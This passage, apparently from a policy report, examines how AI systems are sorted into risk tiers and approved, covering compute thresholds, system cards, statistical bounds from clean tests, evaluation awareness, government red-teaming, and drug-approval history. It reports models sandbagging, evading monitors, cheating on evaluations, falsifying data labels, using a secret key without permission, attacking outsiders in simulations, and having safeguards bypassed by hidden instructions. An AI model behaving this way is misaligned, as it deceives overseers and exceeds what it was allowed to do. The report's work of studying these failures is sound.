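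Europe's exemption should be easier to police because providers must register when they claim it. An authority could pick 50 exempt systems at random and check the reasoning behind each exemption. This would still miss any provider that never thought its system fell under Annex III.

US federal agencies also classify their own systems. Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. High-impact uses require safeguards such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment. The memorandum lists uses that count as high-impact by default, but an agency may conclude that one of its systems on the list doesn't meet the definition. The agency's chief AI officer may also waive a safeguard in writing if complying would increase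 overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses and summaries of any waivers. This is considerably better than New York's arrangement for employers, because the inventories include uses that agencies placed outside the high-impact tier, and readers can challenge any that seem misplaced. The waiver totals are still hard to interpret, because an agency with few waivers may have met the requirements or may have placed few systems in the high-impact tier, where the requirements apply. An inventory also depends on staff reporting what they use. City & State (2026) reported on an audit of New York City's government, which relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

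### Training compute

A threshold based on computing power leaves much less room for interpretation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations, to train it. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

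Developers can estimate the total before they start training. For most language models it is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's line. A provider can change how it describes a product's purpose, but it would have to falsify its records to change this number by much.

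The threshold reliably covers models from companies that spend heavily on training, including models that are no longer remarkable. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, and far more capable systems have come out since. The threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it, and Orrick's list of the main changes in the 2026 amendments doesn't include a new one.

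The models that the threshold misses are more worrying. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, was among the strongest openly available models of its time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Better training methods will let more models through. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, developers could match a model that was exactly at the threshold two years earlier with a ninth of the computing power.

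Training compute also doesn't reflect later gains in capability. A company can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer, giving it tools, or running many copies as a team. The threshold also applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a specialised model for designing proteins, even if that model is dangerous.

The Act partly remedies this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering its abilities and reach, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. This makes the threshold a sensible way to decide which models to examine first, but someone has to notice a dangerous model below the threshold before the Commission can designate that model.

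### Tested capability

Safety frameworks avoid this problem by sorting models according to what they can do. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, it admitted that the levels it had defined in advance had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

Its example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high either, since someone who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to grow it. The company therefore supported an extensive laboratory trial. The results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

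A slow trial can justify stronger safeguards but can hardly ever justify removing them, even when the tested model was harmless. Suppose a trial takes nine months and a company releases a better model every three months. If the trial shows that the old model helped novices a great deal, the newer ones probably do too, so the company should put them in the higher tier. If it shows no help, the result may not apply to a model three generations newer.

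Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards while in doubt, in line with the cut-off formula. This protects the public from Anthropic's own models. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it found that "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for doing so. A company can act on a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, but a government usually needs stronger evidence to impose rules on a whole industry.

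### Autonomy and permissions

Agents can be sorted more directly by what they may do and how much of it a human checks. Bank supervision would be a natural place for such a rule, because American banks have had official guidance on managing their models since 2011, but the current version excludes generative and agentic AI. Three US regulators issued that version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, in April 2026 to replace the earlier guidance. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement by the OCC, one of the three regulators, generative and agentic AI are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

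The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical model for predicting whether a borrower will default. It excludes an agent that reads the prediction, writes to the borrower and changes the loan, although the agent can do more damage. The regulators' reason is understandable, because methods designed for checking a fixed formula may not suit an agent. They also plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems, and Joshi and colleagues note that each bank remains responsible for governing whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, so excluding agents removes less protection than it might seem. The practical danger is that a busy risk department will treat excluded systems as low risk.

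Under Singapore's framework for agents, from IMDA, organisations should consider how sensitive the agent's data is, whether the agent can change records or only read them, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how much it decides for itself. These factors would separate the $200 refund agent from the $20,000 one. But the framework is voluntary and has no fixed tiers, so two companies could both follow it and rate the same agent differently.

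Even a good rating can become outdated without anyone reconsidering it. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial companies, where an agent starts out advising staff, who must confirm each step. The company later drops some confirmations and raises some limits, until the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but is still governed as a cautious pilot. If the retailer raised its refund limit by 20% every quarter, no single increase would look like a new project, but the limit would pass $850 after two years. Requiring a new review whenever the limit has doubled since the last approval would catch this, but requiring one only after a "major change" might not.

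Several researchers and organisations have proposed standard levels of autonomy, so that "level 4" would mean the same thing everywhere. In a 2025 proposal from researchers at the University of Washington, the levels are defined by the user's role, from an operator who directs every step, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to an observer who can only watch and stop the agent. The World Economic Forum recommends that oversight increase with autonomy. That principle is plausible, but these proposals are conceptual and don't establish that independent assessors would give the same agent the same level, or that agents at higher levels cause more harm, all else being equal.

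An agent's level of autonomy is a useful guide to risk only alongside a description of what the agent can access. An agent that sorts photographs unsupervised is highly autonomous but can do almost no damage, while one that drafts bank transfers for a tired person to approve can do a lot despite its lower autonomy.

A single boundary is easier to test. The retailer could let the agent pay a random half of the claims between $100 and $200 on its own and send the rest to an employee, the same kind of split it could use to test a new checking rule. If the employee's review cost more than it saved, the retailer could move the boundary.

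## What tests before release can establish

A frontier company can't release a model just to see whether it would help someone build a weapon, so whoever approves the release has to rely mostly on earlier tests and on an argument about what they show. The retailer has an easier way to check a new refund limit, which is to try it on real claims, because a wrong refund costs little.

### What an approver sees

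The director who signed for the refund agent had a form and a short test report. Frontier companies publish a much longer document, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages. It and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both combine several kinds of evidence.

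| Evidence | What the testers do | A result from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Set the model difficult tasks and measure how well it does | Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon |
| Attempts to provoke misuse | Attack the model with requests or hidden instructions meant to get past its restrictions | Hidden instructions succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases |
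| Behaviour tests | Give the model a reason to break a restriction and watch what it does | Astra tried to get around warnings and barriers in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Argument about the remaining risk | Weigh the results together with the safeguards | Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic ran most of its tests itself, and some didn't settle the question they were meant to answer. In a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Whoever approves a release therefore sees scores that someone has already interpreted.

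The overall judgement can also change for reasons outside the tests. Anthropic attributed its less confident view of misalignment to recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which had revealed something the earlier tests hadn't.

### Showing that a model can, or that it can't

One genuine success, such as Astra breaking into a hardened browser, is enough to show that a model can do something. But testers have to check that the success was genuine, because a model that finds an existing copy of the answer hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

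A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability, refused the task or struggled with a faulty tool. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found both refusals and tool problems. A capable model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this when told to, and could evade monitors designed to catch it. A low score and the absence of an alert are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, though the finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags without being told to.

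To show that a model can't do something, testers have to make other explanations for its failure unlikely. They can pick an easier task that any dangerous use would require, give the model as much help as possible, and see whether it still fails. This works well for weak models. Once a model passes the easier task, as Anthropic's models did with the company's quick biology tests, testers can no longer use this argument, and they don't yet have another to replace it.

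In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because tests could no longer rule out that their new models would help someone create biological weapons, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). None of the three companies had shown that its model would provide such help.

### Ability that a short test misses

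A test can also stop too early, because testers usually limit how many tokens an agent may read and write while working on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured each model by the length of cyber task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model had an 80% chance of completing. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million.

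The models were the same in both cases, so an approver who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated them by a factor of seven. The error is largest for long tasks, which matter most, because they need more tokens and reach the limit first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, so a company that keeps its old limit to keep results comparable will miss more ability with each generation. In AISI's cyber tests, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

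AISI's remedy is to test at several budgets and report the whole curve. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower limit on what the model can do. If the score has levelled off, it is much better evidence of what the model can't do. On a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so the problem doesn't affect all tests equally.

Even a flat curve describes only the tools that the testers used. After release, thousands of users build new ones, and computing power gets cheaper. Suppose an attack takes $8,000 of computing power at release and the price halves every six months. Two years later the same attack costs $500, so many more people can afford it even though the model hasn't changed.

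### The rule of three

Behaviour tests usually measure how often a model does something wrong. The best possible result is a long series of trials without a failure, and we can calculate how much that proves.

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean series very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean series falls to 5%:

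(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.03%. The results are compatible with up to about 300 failures in a million similar uses, though the true number may be zero. An approver would need about three million clean trials to show with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in a million uses.

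If the refund agent had handled all 2,000 old requests correctly, the bound on its error rate would be 0.15%, or up to 15 wrong refunds in a week of 10,000 requests. The retailer can accept that, but a hospital might not accept the same error rate from an agent that changes drug doses.

The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two. AISI tested Astra in simulated cyber challenges where the model could attack outsiders to get ahead. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. That is a large improvement, but the true rate under the stricter instructions could still be as high as 1.3%.

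OpenAI also had Astra redo part of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work. An automated monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and it never gave a 4, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with up to about 55 such actions in a million similar tasks. The monitor gave a 3 in 34 tasks, or about 630 in a million, for example when Astra took a service's secret key and used it without asking. Approval rarely means that testers found no failures, and OpenAI released Astra knowing about these, partly because its predecessor had received more than twice as many such ratings.

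### Why agents strain the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the testers notice every failure. All three assumptions are less likely to hold for agents.

Take independence. Ten thousand trials may really be 100 variations on each of 100 scenarios. If the model reacts the same way to every variation, the testers have only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 3%. Usually the truth lies in between. If each scenario has *m* variations and results within a scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of trials is

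*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 100 variations per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1 between results within a scenario, the 10,000 trials give about as much information as 917 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 300 to about 3,300 per million uses.

Tests also establish less when they are shorter than the jobs customers give the agent. Suppose each test lasts 20 steps and each job lasts 500. If the risk per step stays constant, each job carries 25 times the risk of a test, so 10,000 clean tests are consistent with about 7,500 failures in a million jobs. The risk per step may well rise during a job, since an agent that makes a wrong assumption early tends to build on it. OpenAI's 54,218 tasks don't test this well, because Astra produced only the final turn of each conversation.

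A small difference between the test and real use can also make the calculated bound wrong. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which the model sometimes falsified data labels. In 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it never did so, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, or 0.17% of the time. A tester who had run only the 20,000 trials with the explanation and applied their bound to ordinary prompts would have underestimated the rate by a factor of 11.

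Attackers make the difference larger because they look for cases where a system fails. On OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside content. If each of 15 attempts had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, used a collection of 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. An average failure rate also means little once an attacker has found an input that works, because he can reuse it.

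Finally, a clean result is weaker if the monitor misses some failures. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. This is a concern with Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, much as people who usually speed rarely do so during a driving test.

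Throughout 2025, researchers saw signs that models could detect when they were being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of the runs in which Apollo looked for scheming. The share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Anthropic also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on many variants of three extreme scenarios. It withheld the full results and, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2025), said it didn't trust the model's behaviour in these tests to be representative.

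Li and colleagues, who include researchers from AISI, then measured the ability directly by showing 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asking which were which. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 89% of the time. In each company's family of models, the newest scored highest. The scores don't measure how often a model tries to make this distinction without being asked.

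Apollo had three days to test Astra. The model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator of another frontier model went further and declined to issue an assessment.

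The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But in an experiment in November, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, so the result may not generalise. If it does, an obvious test could understate the newer model's rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

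Anthropic has analyzed models' internal activity to try to measure how awareness of being tested affects their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this analysis linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to the paper, though, Anthropic said little about whether the choices became better or worse. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or attack a target because it thinks the target isn't real. AISI couldn't tell how far the belief that targets weren't real explained Astra's attacks in its simulations.

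How much test recognition weakens the rule of three depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a random half of 10,000 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 5,000 show how it ordinarily behaves, so a clean result allows for up to 600 failures in a million uses instead of 300. That would be a modest loss. But extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, and those are the tests that stand in for a catastrophe. If the model recognises every test in which it could commit serious sabotage, its clean record is no evidence of how often it would do so in real use, and running more of the same tests won't help.

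Testers have some ways to deal with a model's awareness of being tested. When OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, it left out those in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This check misses awareness that a model doesn't express, and Anthropic reported in its assessment of Mythos 5 that such awareness isn't always expressed. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also suppress the signals associated with being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In one experiment, doing so made a model that had been trained to act differently during tests behave as it did with real users. Testers can also build tests from real work, as OpenAI did. When a second model had to tell a real record from a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50%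 expected if the imitation were perfect.

### Whether undecidability makes approval impossible

A broader objection is that Rice's theorem makes it impossible ever to certify a program's behaviour. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953. It applies to properties of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always decide correctly whether the program has it.

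No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever pay a forbidden refund. If one could, we could take any program that makes no payments and write a new one that runs it to the end and then pays a forbidden refund. The new program would break the rule only if the original finished, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

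The theorem is correct, but an approver doesn't need a perfect checker. She has to judge only one agent, and she can refuse permission whenever she isn't satisfied. Compilers for some programming languages similarly reject every program they can't verify to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. Rejecting good programs is a reason to improve the checker, but it doesn't prove that checking is futile.

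Proofs about particular systems are also possible. An engineer can prove that a few lines of code always block refunds above $200, without analysing the model. Rice's theorem does not affect statistical evidence either, so ten thousand independent trials without a failure still limit the plausible failure rate.

The more serious obstacle is the number of possible runs, which is far too large to test in full. It is finite if an agent reads a limited amount of text and must stop after a fixed number of steps, so testers could in principle try every run. But if a model knows 100,000 different tokens, a message of just 100 tokens can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. Proofs also need a precise definition of harm, which a rule such as "Don't mislead the customer" doesn't supply. Rice's theorem rules out a product that can certify any agent for any property without ever making a mistake or declining to answer.

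### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

The problems with clean results matter much less when a test finds something. An attack that gets past a filter shows that the filter can be bypassed, even if the model detected that it was being tested and the attacks weren't a random sample.

Government testers have found many such holes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters, and the testers then tried again. By the end, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. Getting past the whole system was still possible, but it took sophisticated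 methods and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several versions before release. They found a range of weaknesses, some before release and some after, and Anthropic patched several. One attack exposed a more basic weakness, so Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

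The institutes could do much of this because the companies gave them unfinished safeguards, versions of the models without the usual restrictions, and internal documents that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. The work was voluntary and lasted months. The institutes were in contact with OpenAI roughly every week and with Anthropic every day during critical phases. Apollo had three days with Astra, which was too short for anything comparable.

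CAISI made its best-known discovery after a release. In July 2025 it found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. It then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Early access to the product had helped CAISI understand the system, but it found the flaws too late to inform a launch-day decision to approve or reject the release.

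These accounts come from the companies themselves, which don't say how many flaws the testers found before each release or whether anyone would otherwise have exploited them. The accounts are still good evidence that testing changed the safeguards, because both companies describe specific repairs made after specific findings. They don't show that the repaired systems were safe, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for defeating even the best-defended AI systems.

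An approver could estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so its 10 are probably about half of all the flaws, which means there are about 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. With flaws, the estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones and miss the same difficult ones.

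## What approval regimes have achieved

An approver who estimates that four flaws remain in a system still has to decide whether to let people use it. Drug regulators have made decisions like this for decades, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

A regulator can err by approving a product that harms people, or by delaying or rejecting one that would have helped them. Demanding more evidence usually makes the first error rarer and the second more common. The public notices the first error much more easily, so an official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to be too slow. A patient injured by an approved drug can sue and appear on television, while the family of someone who died during a long review may never learn that the drug existed.

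### Harmful drugs and delayed drugs

In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), began asking for more safety evidence before she would approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. While she withheld approval, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but the FDA counted 17 in the United States, where women could get it only through the company's trials or from abroad. Regulators can rarely see what a rejected product would have done, but in this case they could because other countries had sold it.

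Approved drugs can still do great harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of about 12 years. In that time, 32% of the drugs led to a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice, though only three were withdrawn. Drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline had nearly twice as many of these events as others. This may be because rushed decisions are worse, but it may also be because difficult applications take until the deadline.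 Drugs approved in under 200 days had fewer of these events than the rest, so a long review does not in itself show that a product is safe.

Economists have tried to estimate how many people are harmed by delays in drug approval. After thalidomide, a 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year to 16, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. The law may not have caused the whole decline, since research was also becoming harder. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless.

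A later change gives better evidence. In 1992, drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and decide faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that earlier access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000. These figures depend heavily on an economic model and leave out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market. But they suggest that hiring enough reviewers can sometimes reduce delay without much more harm.

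The right balance also depends on the disease. Under the FDA's usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one, an approach similar to the cut-off formula for risk tiers. They would accept a chance of 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. A single standard for every AI system would likewise be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

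### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach American patients by an easier route than drugs do. The manufacturer usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it can often do this without a clinical trial.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate: 40 of 691 devices had been recalled.

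A recall is often a software correction, so these rates don't show how many patients were harmed. Many devices that were never recalled also lack trials, which weakens the link between recalls and missing trials. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorised AI devices (43%). Publicly listed companies made about half of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. These companies may have rushed their products to market, or their products may have had more users to notice faults.

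The timing of the recalls is the most useful finding. If nearly half of them come in the first year, a regulator that watches new devices closely for twelve months can find many of the failures it missed at approval.

### Whether drug-style approval suits frontier AI

Some researchers and executives have proposed an equivalent of the FDA for frontier models. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, examined the idea with Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a government licence depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments, and find four ways in which it fits frontier AI badly.

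The first difficulty is defining the product. A pill contains the same molecule in every pharmacy, but a model becomes a different product when its developer updates it or a customer gives it a payment tool. The second is that there is no agreed list of the harms a frontier model might cause, let alone their probabilities, whereas a regulator testing a heart drug knows roughly which injuries to look for and how to count them. Some AI risks can also spread in a way that a drug's side effects don't, because thieves can copy stolen weights without limit. Finally, the developer, the cloud provider and the businesses that build on the model share responsibility, so licensing one of them controls only part of the risk.

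Carpenter and Ezell argue that governments should learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve their tests before relying on approval, which they don't rule out. Legislatures can address some of the difficulties by defining the product and assigning duties along the supply chain, as medical device laws already do. Not knowing which experiment would show that a model is safe is a more serious objection to approval, because better legal drafting can't resolve it.

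Despite this criticism, approval gives companies a reason to produce evidence. Drug companies pay for large trials mainly because they can't sell a drug without them. If frontier companies had to produce convincing evidence before a launch, they would have a stronger reason to develop better tests. But they might instead learn to pass whatever tests the regulator chose.

### Utah's approval in stages

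A regulator can approve an AI system in stages. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th, and after that checks a weekly sample.

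This design limits both errors. Patients get the service early, and if the AI prescribes badly at first, a physician can stop the prescription. By the 500th patient, the state will have evidence from real use, which no test before release could provide. Even 500 prescriptions without a serious error would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to 0.6%. That rate is probably acceptable for acne cream but wouldn't be for blood thinners, so limiting the AI to a short list of drugs matters as much as the stages.

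The pilot is too new to have shown whether patients do better or worse. Its method also works only when a physician can recognise a bad decision and the harm from one mistake is small. It would be unsafe for questions about a virus, for example, because the model would help the first 100 people before anyone reviewed the results.

### What the US government ordered, requested and offered

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to influence when companies could release frontier models, without a new law from Congress. It used an executive order, export controls, requests to companies and an unpublished framework, which differ considerably in legal force.

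President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

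Those 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. The government and the developer would choose the partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems first.

A classified benchmark is harder to train for than a public one, and it doesn't reveal to attackers what to aim at. But a developer has to ask the government whether its model crosses the threshold, whereas it can check a limit on training compute itself.

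The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This does not ban licensing. Another clause preserves the powers other laws give federal departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, with strong safeguards, while a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity got Mythos 5, with fewer. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

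On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

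| Date in 2026 | What happened | Its status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | The executive order invited developers to share models before release | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Commerce required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Ordered |
| 12 June | Anthropic disabled both models for all users | Anthropic's way of complying |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted listed organisations from the licence for Mythos 5 | Order relaxed |
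| 26 June | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only | Requested |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models | Order withdrawn, after commitments from Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public | The company's decision, according to the White House |
| August | Officials showed selected companies the finished framework | Voluntary and unpublished |

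### How the restrictions ended

The restrictions on Anthropic ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick issued a letter exempting a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. Four days later, he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it reported blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also said that CAISI, the federal testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

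In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. None of these promises sets a measurable standard. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter, report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

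OpenAI never received such an order, but two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access and that the government would approve customers one by one. OpenAI confirmed in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had limited the release at the government's request, but said such a process should not become the long-term default.

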